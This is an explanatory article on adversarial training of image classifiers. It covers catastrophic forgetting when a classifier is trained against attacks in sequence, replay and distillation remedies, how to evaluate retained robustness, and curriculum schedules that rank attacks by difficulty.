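# Replay buffers and curriculum schedules against catastrophic forgetting in adversarially trained classifiers

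## Adversarial training and continual learning in brief

Adversarial training makes a classifier harder to fool. During training, the developer runs an attack on the classifier and trains it to label the altered inputs correctly. The resulting model usually resists that attack and close variants, but it can fail almost completely against a different kind of attack. If the developer then trains it against the new kind, it may lose much of its resistance to the first. Researchers call such a sharp loss of earlier performance catastrophic forgetting. Two remedies come from machine learning more broadly. Replay brings earlier attacks back into training, sometimes by storing examples in a replay buffer, and a curriculum orders attacks by difficulty.

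### Classifiers and adversarial examples

An image classifier takes the numbers that make up a picture and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Its answer is the class with the highest probability. The probabilities depend on the classifier's weights, often many millions of numbers, denoted together by θ in the formulas below.

The loss, L(θ, x, y), measures how wrong a classifier with weights θ is on a picture x whose true label is y. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the true class. A probability of 99% gives a loss of about 0.01, and a probability of 1% gives about 4.6. For each batch of pictures, the training program computes the gradient (how the loss would change with each weight) and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

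An attacker can use the same calculation to increase the loss by changing the picture and leaving the weights alone. *Curriculum Adversarial Training* (Cai, Du and colleagues, 2018) defines an adversarial example as an input x* that the classifier gets wrong even though its distance from the original x is at most ε, the perturbation budget.

A budget must be stated with its norm, the rule for measuring distance. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, so an attack can use most of an ℓ2 budget on a few pixels. For small colour photographs, the customary budget is 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attack may change every value by up to 8 levels. A value of 120, for example, may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. In a photograph of 32 by 32 pixels with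 three colour values per pixel, the attack may change all 3,072 values this way.

Most people will still see a horse, but *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer et al., 2024) shows a horse picture, altered within the same 8/255 budget, that people no longer agree is a horse. Based on a small study with human volunteers, the paper estimates that the original label no longer fits roughly 10% of adversarial pictures. A perfect score at 8/255 is therefore probably out of reach for both classifiers and people.

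The standard explanation for why such small changes matter comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). Suppose a model multiplies n input values by n weights of average size m and adds up the results. Shifting every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the output by εmn. The total effect therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though each pixel still changes by only ε. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same method to work.

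### Two gradient attacks

That argument led them to the fast gradient sign method, FGSM, which needs a single gradient calculation:

$$x^{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, and sgn keeps only the sign of each entry. Every colour value therefore moves by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss.

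Projected gradient descent, PGD(k), takes k smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here α is the step size, and the projection Π moves any value outside the budget back to its edge. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) start from a random point inside the budget. On colour photographs, they trained with seven steps of 2 levels each under a budget of 8. These steps could add up to 14 levels, so the projection is needed to keep the attack within the budget. Cai and colleagues start from the original picture and set α to ε/k, so their steps can never exceed the budget. Two papers that both report PGD(7) may therefore have run slightly different attacks. In both versions, more steps generally bring the attack closer to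 the worst picture the budget allows. With k = 1, the version of Cai and colleagues is the same as FGSM.

### The min-max problem and one training step

Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as a single optimisation problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

S is the set of changes that the attack may make, D is the distribution from which the labelled pictures come, and 𝔼 is the average over it. The inner part looks for the change δ that does the most damage to a given picture. The outer part looks for weights that keep this worst-case loss low on average. Since nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, PGD stands in for it. One training step then goes like this:

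1. Draw a batch of pictures with their labels.
2. Hold the weights fixed and run PGD(k) on each picture against those weights.
3. Compute the loss on the altered pictures, using the original labels, and its gradient with respect to the weights.
4. Move the weights a little against that gradient, and throw the altered pictures away.

Step 3 is not obviously valid, because the worst δ changes whenever the weights do. Under Danskin's theorem, the gradient at the inner maximum gives the right direction for the outer problem if the functions are smooth. Real networks break the theorem's conditions because they have kinks and PGD finds only approximate maxima. Mądry and colleagues rely instead on experiments, in which the adversarial loss fell steadily.

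Discarding the adversarial examples in step 4 matters for everything that follows. Goodfellow and colleagues were already regenerating theirs continually, because examples that fooled an earlier version of the model may no longer fool the current one. This regeneration is also why adversarial training takes so much compute. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training iteration with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much compute as an ordinary one.

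Training with an attack that needs less compute than PGD can fail badly. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on FGSM examples with a large perturbation budget, the networks learned to handle that narrow set of examples but showed no robustness to PGD.

### What the attacker knows

FGSM and PGD as written above require the model's weights to compute the gradient. An attack made with full knowledge of the model's internals is a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows nothing of the internals and must either work from the model's outputs or train a substitute model and make adversarial examples against that, which often fool the original model too. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) printed an altered photograph of a washing machine, and a phone app misclassified the printout even though they had used a different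 model to alter the photograph. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge and might know the network's design and training data but not its weights. The taxonomy of adversarial machine learning from the US standards institute, NIST (2025), includes attacker knowledge among its criteria, and slides by Vassilev give the same three levels.

These attacks differ greatly in strength. Mądry and colleagues had a network that classified 87.3% of unaltered test photographs correctly. Its accuracy was 50.0% under white-box PGD(7), 64.2% when the PGD(7) examples came from a separately trained copy of the network, and 86.0% when they came from a copy without adversarial training. A developer who ran only the last test would wrongly conclude that the network was robust. Mądry and colleagues call both transfer tests "black-box", but an attacker who can build such a copy has partial knowledge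 of the network, so it is worth checking what the attacker had access to in each experiment instead of relying on the label.

### Datasets and a yardstick

Most of the evidence comes from a few image datasets. MNIST contains small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and SVHN contains colour images of house numbers. CIFAR-10 contains 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. CIFAR-100 has images of the same size in a hundred classes. ImageNet has far more photographs, which are also larger, in a thousand classes. Adversarial training on all of ImageNet takes a lot of computation, so researchers often use a subset such as the ten-class ImageNette.

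A remedy for forgetting that works on MNIST may well not work on photographs, because robustness is easier to achieve on MNIST. In 2017 Mądry and colleagues reached 89.3% accuracy on MNIST against their strongest PGD attack, which could change each pixel by up to 0.3 of the full brightness range, or about 76 levels out of 255. On CIFAR-10 they reached 45.8%, even though the attack could change each pixel by only 8 levels.

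Measured robustness also depends on the strength of the attack. That same CIFAR-10 network scored 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against PGD(7) and 45.8% against PGD(20). To make results comparable, researchers have largely settled on AutoAttack, a fixed suite of attacks that *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes as still standard. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists its four parts: two automatically tuned versions of PGD; FAB, which looks for the nearest class boundary; and Square Attack, which needs no gradients.

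In April 2026, the best CIFAR-10 model on the public leaderboard RobustBench classified 73.71% of test images correctly under AutoAttack at 8/255. Bartoldson and colleagues built the model in 2024 with 300 million synthetic training images, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranked it first in June 2026. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports a higher figure, 75.28%, for a modified version called MeanSparse, but RobustBench records that a stronger attack cuts that version to 73.10%. For comparison, the leaderboard lists 44.04% for the 2017 method of Mądry and colleagues, and a network with no defence classifies 94.78% of unaltered images correctly and 0.0% under attack.

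Few experiments on forgetting use nearly that much data, so a small network with ordinary training is a fairer comparison. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack for a ResNet-18, a common small design. Robust models are also less accurate on unaltered images. The 98 that Bunzel compared on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 scored on average 7.59 points below undefended networks of the same or similar design.

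### Attacks that arrive after deployment

All of these scores concern one set S of allowed changes, and an attacker can choose another. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) describes an organisation that trains a model against the attacks it knows and deploys it before a research group publishes a new type. In their experiments, a CIFAR-10 network adversarially trained against ℓ2 attacks had 69.7% accuracy under those attacks but 2.08% under StAdv, an attack that shifts parts of the picture slightly instead of recolouring them.

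The obvious way to defend against a new attack is joint training, which retrains the model from scratch on every known attack together. Dai and colleagues timed several versions of this with four attacks on CIFAR-10. Training on the worst attack for each image took 61.09 hours, training on all four equally took 51.55, and drawing one attack at random for each batch took 13.15. Their own method, which adds the attacks one after another, took 26.86 hours in total, longer than the random draw. But 17.17 of those hours went into the first model, and each later attack added only about three, whereas joint training has to repeat its full run for every new attack.

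Zhou and Hua (2024) add in *Defense without Forgetting* that privacy rules or the law may deny a defender access to the data used to train an earlier defence. Joint training would then be impossible, regardless of computing power. This obstacle applies less often than the computing demands of joint training, since many defenders keep their training images and can rerun any published attack.

Continual learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with this kind of problem, in which a model learns a succession of tasks without starting afresh each time. Here each new attack is a task. The classes stay the same throughout, and a cat remains a cat under every attack, which makes the problem milder than one in which new classes keep appearing. Methods fall into a few families:

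- Replay mixes material from earlier tasks, or a substitute for it, into training on the new one.
- Weight penalties estimate which weights mattered most for earlier tasks and add a cost for changing them.
- Distillation keeps a copy of the old model and trains the new one to give similar outputs.
- Parameter isolation sets aside separate weights for separate tasks.

A defender can replay ordinary training examples only if they were saved, but can regenerate adversarial examples by rerunning the attack. This requires the attack code and the original images, and it produces new examples fitted to the current weights. The alternatives are to save the old adversarial examples or to settle for altered versions of the current data, labelled by the old model.

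Curricula are used for a different reason, which is that a strong attack at the very beginning of training may be too much for an untrained network. Mądry and colleagues saw small networks collapse under PGD training into giving the same answer for every picture. Cai and colleagues proposed starting with weak attacks and strengthening them as the model learns to resist them, which requires some way of ranking attacks by difficulty. With a curriculum, the trainer has every attack from the start and chooses the order, whereas after deployment the order depends on what attackers discover. In both cases the classifier trains on attacks in sequence, and training on later ones can undo what it learned from earlier ones.

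## What it means for a classifier to forget a defence

A developer trains a classifier against PGD, then against a second attack, and finds that it now misclassifies more PGD images than before. The classifier may have forgotten the first defence. The developer may also have tested it on old images that no longer represent what PGD would generate against the current model. The second attack may have been so weak that training on it ruined the model regardless of its earlier training. Or the network may be unable to resist both attacks at once. A definition of forgetting has to distinguish these problems because replay suits some of them much better than others.

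### Running the earlier attack afresh

Write θₖ for the weights after the k-th stage of training and Aᵢ for the attack used in stage i. The accuracy that matters, over N test pictures, is

$$R_{k,i} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\Big[f_{\theta_k}\big(A_i(x_n,y_n;\theta_k)\big)=y_n\Big]$$

where f is the classifier's answer and the bracket counts 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The weights θₖ appear twice, because the attack makes its pictures against the same updated model that then has to classify them. The classifier has forgotten attack i by stage k if R_{k,i} is clearly lower than R_{i,i}, its accuracy just after it trained against that attack.

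A test on saved examples uses images that the attack generated against older weights. This can make a defence look stronger than it is, because an attack fitted to one model is usually weaker against another, as the transfer tests of Mądry and colleagues showed.

Saved examples can also exaggerate how much of a defence a classifier has lost. Suppose a model classifies 50 of 100 attacked pictures correctly both before and after an update, but not the same 50. A developer who saved only the 50 pictures it classified correctly before the update will find that the updated model fails on some of them, and may call this forgetting even though the attack succeeds no more often than before.

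### Two defences that fit together, and two that do not

A model with two weights, a and b, is enough to show how forgetting differs from conflict. Its risk (average loss) is a² under the earlier attack and (a+b−1)² under the new one. Training against the earlier attack has left the model at (0,0), where the earlier risk is 0 and the new risk is 1.

When training continues on the new risk alone, the gradient is (2(a+b−1), 2(a+b−1)). Its two entries are equal, so gradient descent raises a and b by the same amount at every step and stops at (0.5,0.5), where a+b=1. The new risk is now 0, but the earlier risk has risen to 0.25. This increase was avoidable, because both risks are 0 at (0,1). The new risk is 0 everywhere on the line a+b=1, and gradient descent stopped at the point nearest to where it started.

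Replay fixes this by adding the earlier risk back. The gradient of the sum at (0.5,0.5) is (1,0), so gradient descent lowers a, which makes a+b fall below 1, then raises b to compensate, and ends at (0,1).

If the earlier risk is a² and the new risk is (a−1)², no value of a makes both zero, because the first is lowest at a=0 and the second at a=1. Training on the new risk alone raises the earlier one to 1. If replay gives the earlier risk a weight w and the new one a weight 1−w, the best setting is a=1−w, with an earlier risk of (1−w)² and a new risk of w². Changing w therefore lowers one risk only by raising the other. Equal weights leave both at 0.25, while w=0.2 gives an earlier risk of 0.64 and a new risk of 0.04.

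Fixing b at 0 turns the first pair of risks into the second. The extra weight allowed the model to satisfy both risks in the first pair, and extra weights may do the same in real networks. Dai and colleagues suggest that a model may need more capacity as the range of attacks it must resist grows. A larger network may therefore resolve a conflict that occurs in a small one.

Defending against FGSM should not, in principle, conflict with defending against PGD at the same perturbation budget, since PGD could also produce any image that FGSM produces. A model that resisted every change within the budget would resist both attacks. If training on FGSM destroys a defence against PGD, the cause must be something other than a conflict between the two defences.

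### Catastrophic overfitting

One candidate for forgetting a defence is catastrophic overfitting, a failure of FGSM training. Wong, Rice and Kolter named it in *Fast is better than free* (2020), after runs in which accuracy under PGD suddenly dropped to 0%, even on the training images. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2021) defines it as a sudden rise in accuracy under the weaker attack used for training, accompanied by a sudden fall in accuracy under a stronger attack.

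Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, recorded a clear case of forgetting in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at 8/255. Around epoch 23 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), the model's accuracy against PGD attacks fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while its accuracy against FGSM attacks jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Over five runs, models trained with FGSM ended with 0.00% accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack, compared with 50.48% for models trained with PGD(10).

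A model can resist the full FGSM step and still fail against smaller steps within the same budget. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli found that after the collapse, a new class boundary appears on the straight line between the original image and the FGSM image, so a small step fools the model more often than a large one. Huang, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size*, likewise found the highest loss in the middle of the allowed range. FGSM always steps to the far end of the range, where the model is right again, so training never includes the images that fool it. PGD takes smaller steps and reaches the middle, where the model fails.

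Catastrophic overfitting is a gap in accuracy between attacks, and it appears on both training and test images. Huang and colleagues warn against confusing it with robust overfitting, which is a gap between training and test images under the same attack.

In the more recent *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Chao Pan saved checkpoints every 100 batches through a collapse. Between two consecutive checkpoints, PGD(10) accuracy fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. Pan then moved in a straight line from a running average of the weights, which was still robust, to the collapsed weights. The training loss changed by at most 7.5% along this line, but the model lost 69–77% of its robustness. This is similar to the line a+b=1 in the first pair of risks, along which the new risk is constant but the earlier one varies.

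*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) offers a different account, in which the model overfits to the change FGSM makes to the input as if it were a backdoor trigger, a pattern that sets off a fixed response. The two accounts may well be compatible, since one describes where the weights move and the other describes how the resulting network behaves.

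Catastrophic overfitting can happen in models trained only on FGSM, and developers can often avoid it without replay. Using early stopping in both cases, Andriushchenko and Flammarion raised PGD accuracy from 36.35% to 45.35% just by cutting the FGSM step from 8 levels to 7.

The damage is also quick to repair. In *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training*, Li, Jana and colleagues (2020) found that a model trained on FGSM with a random starting point could collapse and recover by itself within a few batches. They inferred that a collapsed model is fundamentally different from an ordinary non-robust one. To test this, they removed the random start and switched to PGD training for a few batches whenever PGD accuracy suddenly dropped. The model collapsed several times but regained its robustness. Such quick recovery suggests that the collapse hides a defence more than it erases it. A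 developer could do the same after any sequence of attacks to see how fast the old defence returns.

### What happens without protection

Zhou and Hua measured how much a classifier forgets when nothing is done to prevent it. They trained a large network, WRN-34-10, on two kinds of CIFAR-10 images in sequence, chosen from FGSM examples, PGD(10) examples, and clean (unaltered) images. Both attacks had a budget of 8/255. The table gives the accuracy (%) after each sequence and after joint training on the same two tasks.

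| Order of training | First task | Second task | First task, joint | Second task, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, then FGSM | 70.60 | 49.30 | 86.10 | 47.65 |
| FGSM, then clean | 34.90 | 83.83 | 57.65 | 86.10 |
| Clean, then PGD | 71.09 | 45.52 | 72.58 | 44.86 |
| PGD, then clean | 15.19 | 83.59 | 44.86 | 72.58 |
| FGSM, then PGD | 34.90 | 35.21 | 49.81 | 42.56 |
| PGD, then FGSM | 17.14 | 60.24 | 42.56 | 49.81 |

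The two largest losses are both in accuracy under PGD. The network trained on PGD and then FGSM scored 17.14% under PGD, against 42.56% for joint training. The network trained on PGD and then clean images scored 15.19%, against 44.86%. The definition above requires PGD accuracy just after the PGD stage, which the table does not give, but the 45.52% scored by the network that trained on PGD last is a reasonable substitute.

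Catastrophic overfitting could account for much of the first loss. The budget of 8/255 is above the 6/255 at which Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that plain FGSM training starts to fail, though they used a smaller network. The scores also fit this explanation, since FGSM accuracy is 43 points higher than PGD accuracy, while the gap for joint training is only about 7.

But 17.14% is not zero, so this is not a typical collapse. Averaging Andriushchenko and Flammarion's scores from before and after their collapse would give about 20% under PGD and 65% under FGSM, which is fairly close to Zhou and Hua's results. Zhou and Hua give a single figure for each result, so it is hard to tell whether they averaged good and bad runs, stopped training mid-collapse, or saw something else.

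It is also unclear from the other datasets whether catastrophic overfitting explains the loss. On MNIST, the same order of training left accuracy at 2.56% under PGD and 96.96% under FGSM, a far clearer case of catastrophic overfitting. On CIFAR-100, it left 20.89% under PGD and 30.47% under FGSM, with no sign of a collapse, and the PGD figure was only slightly below the 21.45% from joint training. The loss is therefore largest where the signs of overfitting are strongest, but the same pattern appears when the second stage uses clean images and there is no attack to overfit to. PGD accuracy is then 3.72% on MNIST, 15.19% on CIFAR-10 and 20.21% on CIFAR-100.

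Knowing the PGD accuracy of the same network trained on FGSM alone would help interpret this result. If it were also around 17%, the earlier PGD training would have had no lasting effect on PGD accuracy, and we would learn more about FGSM than about memory from the result. An accuracy of zero would mean that some of the old defence had survived.

The second loss is better evidence of forgetting because it did not involve FGSM, but some of it seems to come from a conflict between clean accuracy and PGD robustness. Joint training kept PGD accuracy at 44.86% but reached only 72.58% on clean images, 11 points less than the network that trained on clean images last. A developer who restored the PGD defence by replay would probably lose some of those 11 points.

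Some of the numbers are also odd. FGSM accuracy is 34.90% both after a clean second stage and after a PGD second stage. This could be chance, but a copying error seems likelier. The joint FGSM score for the same pair of tasks is 47.65% in one column and 57.65% in the next, so at least one of these must be wrong. After training on FGSM and then PGD, accuracy is slightly lower under FGSM than under PGD (34.90% against 35.21%), although PGD is the stronger attack. The same copying error could explain this, but the pattern recurs in a three-stage run of clean images, FGSM and PGD, which ended at 40.70% under FGSM and 44.04% under PGD. These problems don't account for a 25-point loss, but differences of a few points in these results deserve little weight.

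In *Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training*, Wang, Wang and Qian (2025) trained a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 against FGSM, then Square Attack, then BruSLeAttack, which changes only a few pixels. The network became less resistant to earlier attacks as training went on. Overfitting to FGSM cannot easily explain the later losses, because FGSM came first. However, the set-up treats each attack as a dataset of adversarial pictures, so the decline may partly reflect the saved-example problem.

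### Forgetting under a single attack

Wang and Ding (2025) argue in *Exploring the Forgetting in Adversarial Training* that adversarial training involves forgetting even when the attack never changes. PGD generates adversarial images using the model's current weights, so the images from epoch 100 differ from those from epoch 10. Each period of training is therefore a separate task, and the model is never trained on the earlier images again.

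Wang and Ding tested for forgetting by dividing training into five stages and saving only the adversarial examples from each stage that the model classified correctly at the time. The final model's average accuracy across the five sets was 89.97% on CIFAR-10, 86.51% on CIFAR-100 and 75.62% on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, all with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Wang and Ding interpreted the shortfall from 100% as forgetting.

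Wang and Ding use the saved-example test, which has the selection problem described above. They removed the examples that the model got wrong at first, so every set starts at 100% and almost any change in the weights will lower the score. They do not count the removed examples that the model later got right.

If the model were gradually forgetting, it should do worst on the oldest examples and best on the newest. On CIFAR-10, its scores on the five stages, from oldest to newest, are 88.36%, 91.43%, 89.21%, 90.65% and 90.21%, with hardly any trend. The model also fails on about a tenth of the examples from the last stage, which it had barely had time to forget. TinyImageNet gives better evidence of forgetting, though only the first stage stands out, with a score of 58.98% compared with between 75% and 82% on the other four.

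In a second experiment, they saved the adversarial examples from the end of each stage and trained a fresh model on these sets one after another. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy on the first set fell from 93.30% to 42.24% by the end. This shows that the sets differ enough for a network to forget one while learning another. But training on fixed examples is not adversarial training, in which the attack keeps adapting, and a model trained this way would not be expected to be very robust.

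Their remedy, Adaptive Multi-teacher Self-distillation (AMS), saves a copy of the model every 20 epochs and trains the current model to give similar answers to all of the copies. For an adversarial picture x′, the loss is

$$L = L_{\text{adv}} + \frac{\lambda}{\sum_j w_j}\sum_j w_j\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(h_{\theta_j}(x')\,\|\,h_\theta(x')\big)$$

L_adv is the ordinary adversarial loss, h gives a model's class probabilities, and D_KL measures how far the current model's probabilities are from those of saved copy j. The weight wⱼ is the probability that copy j gives to the true class, so a copy that is badly wrong about a picture has little influence on the loss for that picture. Wang and Ding set λ to 0.5.

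AMS makes models more robust. With a small network on CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 47.70% to 51.63%, while clean accuracy fell slightly, from 85.29% to 84.45%. AutoAttack generates new examples against the final model, so these results avoid the problem with saved examples. The gain is smaller for models that are stronger to begin with. A larger network trained with a million synthetic images went from 63.31% to 63.97%.

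It is unclear whether distillation from earlier copies works by preventing forgetting. Wang and Ding tried plain replay with a buffer of 500,000 saved examples, ten for every CIFAR-10 training image. It raised AutoAttack accuracy by only 0.11 points, to 47.81%, and lowered clean accuracy to 82.72%. If losing old examples had been holding the model back, replaying so many of them should have helped more. Distillation may help mainly by steadying training. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that also penalises differences between a model's outputs on clean and altered images. Its PGD(20) accuracy fell 3.28 points between the best checkpoint and the last, but only 0.58 points when AMS was added. Wang and Ding only conjecture that forgetting contributes to this decline.

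### Average accuracy, union accuracy and backward transfer

Once a model has faced several attacks, there are several ways to sum up its results, and they can disagree. Take three attacks, A, B and C, learned in that order. These invented accuracies come from running every attack afresh after every stage:

| After training on | Under A | Under B | Under C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 12% | 8% |
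| B | 41% | 48% | 15% |
| C | 30% | 44% | 55% |

Average accuracy is the mean of the last row, (30+44+55)/3 = 43%. It is the right measure if each attack is equally likely and the attacker cannot choose among them.

Union accuracy is the share of pictures that the model classifies correctly under every attack. It can't be calculated from the table. It cannot exceed the lowest score, 30%, but it may be far lower. For example, a model might classify six out of ten pictures correctly under each of two attacks. If they are the same six pictures, union accuracy is 60%. If they are pictures 1 to 6 under one attack and 5 to 10 under the other, the model classifies only pictures 5 and 6 correctly under both, and union accuracy is 20%. Average accuracy is 60% in both cases. Union accuracy is the better measure when an attacker can try every attack.

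In the Zhou and Hua table, the network trained on PGD and then FGSM averages 38.69% accuracy over the two attacks, and the one trained in the opposite order averages 35.06%. The first network has the higher average, but its union accuracy can be at most 17.14%, its accuracy against PGD, because an attacker would use PGD.

Backward transfer measures the change since each attack was new. With T attacks,

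$$\text{BWT}=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\big(R_{T,i}-R_{i,i}\big)$$

In the invented example, accuracy under attack A fell from 50% to 30% and accuracy under attack B fell from 48% to 44%. Backward transfer is therefore (−20−4)/2 = −12 points. The average excludes the last attack because no further training follows it.

A backward transfer near zero is a good result only if the model learned a defence in the first place. A model that scores 5% under an attack just after training on it, and 5% at the end, has a perfect backward transfer of 0 for that attack. A method that stops a network from learning much will therefore look excellent on this measure, so papers should report accuracies alongside it. Definitions of forgetting also vary. Wang and Ding give a formula that averages over only the earlier stages, but most of the scores they print are 100 minus the average accuracy over all five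 stages.

### Checking a claim that a defence survived

Most published defences against adversarial examples have failed when other researchers tested them properly, according to Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. Their advice was for defences in general, but a claim that a model has kept an old defence needs the same scrutiny, along with a comparison that shows what it could have kept. Four checks cover most of what can go wrong:

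1. Rerun every earlier attack on the final model. The attacker should also know about the remedy and adapt to it. Carlini and colleagues consider tests with unadapted attacks to be of very limited use, since standard attacks may fail against a new defence merely because nobody tuned them for it.

2. Try stronger attacks that played no part in training. After the collapse in Pan's experiment, a three-step PGD attack reported accuracy rising to 86% while a ten-step one broke the model. Even ten steps may not be enough: one of Pan's collapsed runs kept a high PGD(10) score on validation pictures although its robustness on test pictures had gone. The set should include an attack that needs no gradients, such as Square Attack, because a model can have misleading gradients without being any harder to fool.

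3. Increase the perturbation budget and confirm that accuracy falls. A larger budget includes every change that a smaller one allows, so a working attack cannot do worse with it. With a very large budget, accuracy should drop to the level of guessing. Zhou and Hua have a result that fails this check. They trained in sequence with PGD budgets of 8/255 and 80/255, and whichever of the two they meant by "strong", one of their unprotected networks was more accurate under the larger budget. Joint training scored about 37% under both. If they kept their usual ten steps of 2 levels, the attack could move a colour value at most 20 levels from its starting point and would have used little of the larger budget.

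4. Compare the result with joint training, using the same network and attacks. If joint training resists both attacks and sequential training does not, the loss was avoidable and replay has something to recover. If joint training also does badly, the attacks may conflict, or the network may be too small. Joint training is a reference point and not a strict ceiling: the network that Zhou and Hua trained on clean pictures and then PGD reached 45.52% under PGD with no protection at all, slightly more than the 44.86% of joint training.

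## Measuring attack difficulty and scheduling attacks by it

To build a curriculum, a trainer has to rank attacks by difficulty. Cai and colleagues ranked them by number of steps, so PGD(7) counts as harder than PGD(3). A trainer could also use the perturbation budget, convergence (how close the attack has come to the worst image its budget allows), or the loss that the altered images cause on the current model. Steps and budget are fixed settings of the attack, but convergence and loss depend on the model's weights, so the trainer has to keep measuring them as the model changes.

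These measures can rank the same two attacks differently. Suppose an attack may change only one pixel. As the pixel gets brighter, the loss rises to a small peak of 1.5 at 2 levels, dips, and then rises to a higher peak at 7 levels. At 8 levels, the loss has fallen to 2.4 and its slope is −1.5. Attack P has a budget of 4 levels and takes ten steps of 1 level. It reaches the small peak after two steps and stays there because the slope there is zero. Attack Q is FGSM with a budget of 8 levels, so it moves 8 levels in one step.

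| Measure | Attack P | Attack Q | Harder attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 10 | 1 | P |
| Budget | 4 levels | 8 levels | Q |
| Convergence (0 is best) | 0 | 24 | P |
| Loss | 1.5 | 2.4 | Q |

Scheduling attacks by steps or convergence would put Q before P, while scheduling them by budget or loss would put P first.

Images differ in difficulty too. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) tracks the 10,000 hardest training images through PGD training. When the learning rate dropped at epoch 100, the model began to classify more of these images correctly, but its robust accuracy on test images began to fall rapidly. The effect was worse with larger perturbation budgets. Strong attacks on images that are already hard may therefore teach the model little that carries over to new images.

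### Dynamic adversarial training

The convergence measure comes from Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*. They objected to counting steps because extra steps can overshoot a peak. In their own tests, models trained with anything from 10 to 40 steps of ε/6 ended up about equally robust. Their alternative is the first-order stationary condition:

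$$c(x^k)=\max_{x\in X}\,\langle x-x^k,\,g\rangle=\varepsilon\|g\|_1-\langle x^k-x^0,\,g\rangle,\qquad g=\nabla_x L(\theta,x^k,y)$$

Here x⁰ is the original picture, xᵏ is the picture after k steps, and X is the set of pictures within the budget. The angle brackets mean multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the results, and ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in g. The formula assumes the loss changes linearly and estimates how much more the attack could raise it by moving elsewhere within its budget. For Attack Q, the estimate is 8 × 1.5 − 8 × (−1.5) = 24.

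The score is zero if the gradient is zero, or if every colour value has moved by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. An attack can score zero without finding the worst picture, as Attack P does at its small peak. On CIFAR-10, though, PGD(10) pictures with lower scores fooled the model more often.

Wang and colleagues noticed that the values were much lower at epoch 10 than at epochs 60 or 100, and suspected that the model was overfitting to strong attacks early in training. A simpler explanation is that the measure is proportional to the gradient, so a model whose outputs still barely depend on the image will score low under almost any attack. Their next experiment is better evidence. They replaced PGD with FGSM for the first 20 of 120 epochs, and the final model was more robust.

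Dynamic adversarial training turns this into a schedule with a falling threshold:

$$c_t=\max\Big(c_{\max}-\frac{t\,c_{\max}}{T'},\;0\Big)$$

On CIFAR-10, they set c_max to 0.5 and T′ to 100, so the threshold is 0.5 at the start, 0.25 at epoch 50, and zero for the last 20 epochs. In epoch t, the training program does the following:

1. Run PGD on each picture in the batch, with at most ten steps of ε/4.
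2. After each step, compute c for every picture.
3. Stop attacking any picture whose c has fallen to the threshold, and continue with the others.
4. Train on the resulting pictures.

Early on, the program accepts pictures from a half-finished attack. By the end, nearly every picture goes through all ten steps. (The comparison sign in the published pseudocode points the wrong way, but the comment beside it matches step 3.)

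### Friendly adversarial training

PGD keeps altering a picture even after the model has got it wrong. The picture may end up deep among those of another class, and the model then struggles to learn its true label without spoiling the other class. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, proposed training on the mildest picture that still fools the model:

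$$\tilde x=\arg\min_{x'\in X} L(\theta,x',y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad L(\theta,x',y)-\min_j L(\theta,x',j)\ge\rho$$

The constraint requires the model to favor some wrong class j over the true class y by a margin of at least ρ. In practice, Zhang and colleagues stop PGD early. The algorithm checks the model's prediction before every step. Once the prediction is wrong, it takes τ more steps and stops, with a limit of K steps in total. With τ = 0, it stops as soon as the model misclassifies the input, and with τ = K it is ordinary PGD. They recommend a τ between 0 and 3.

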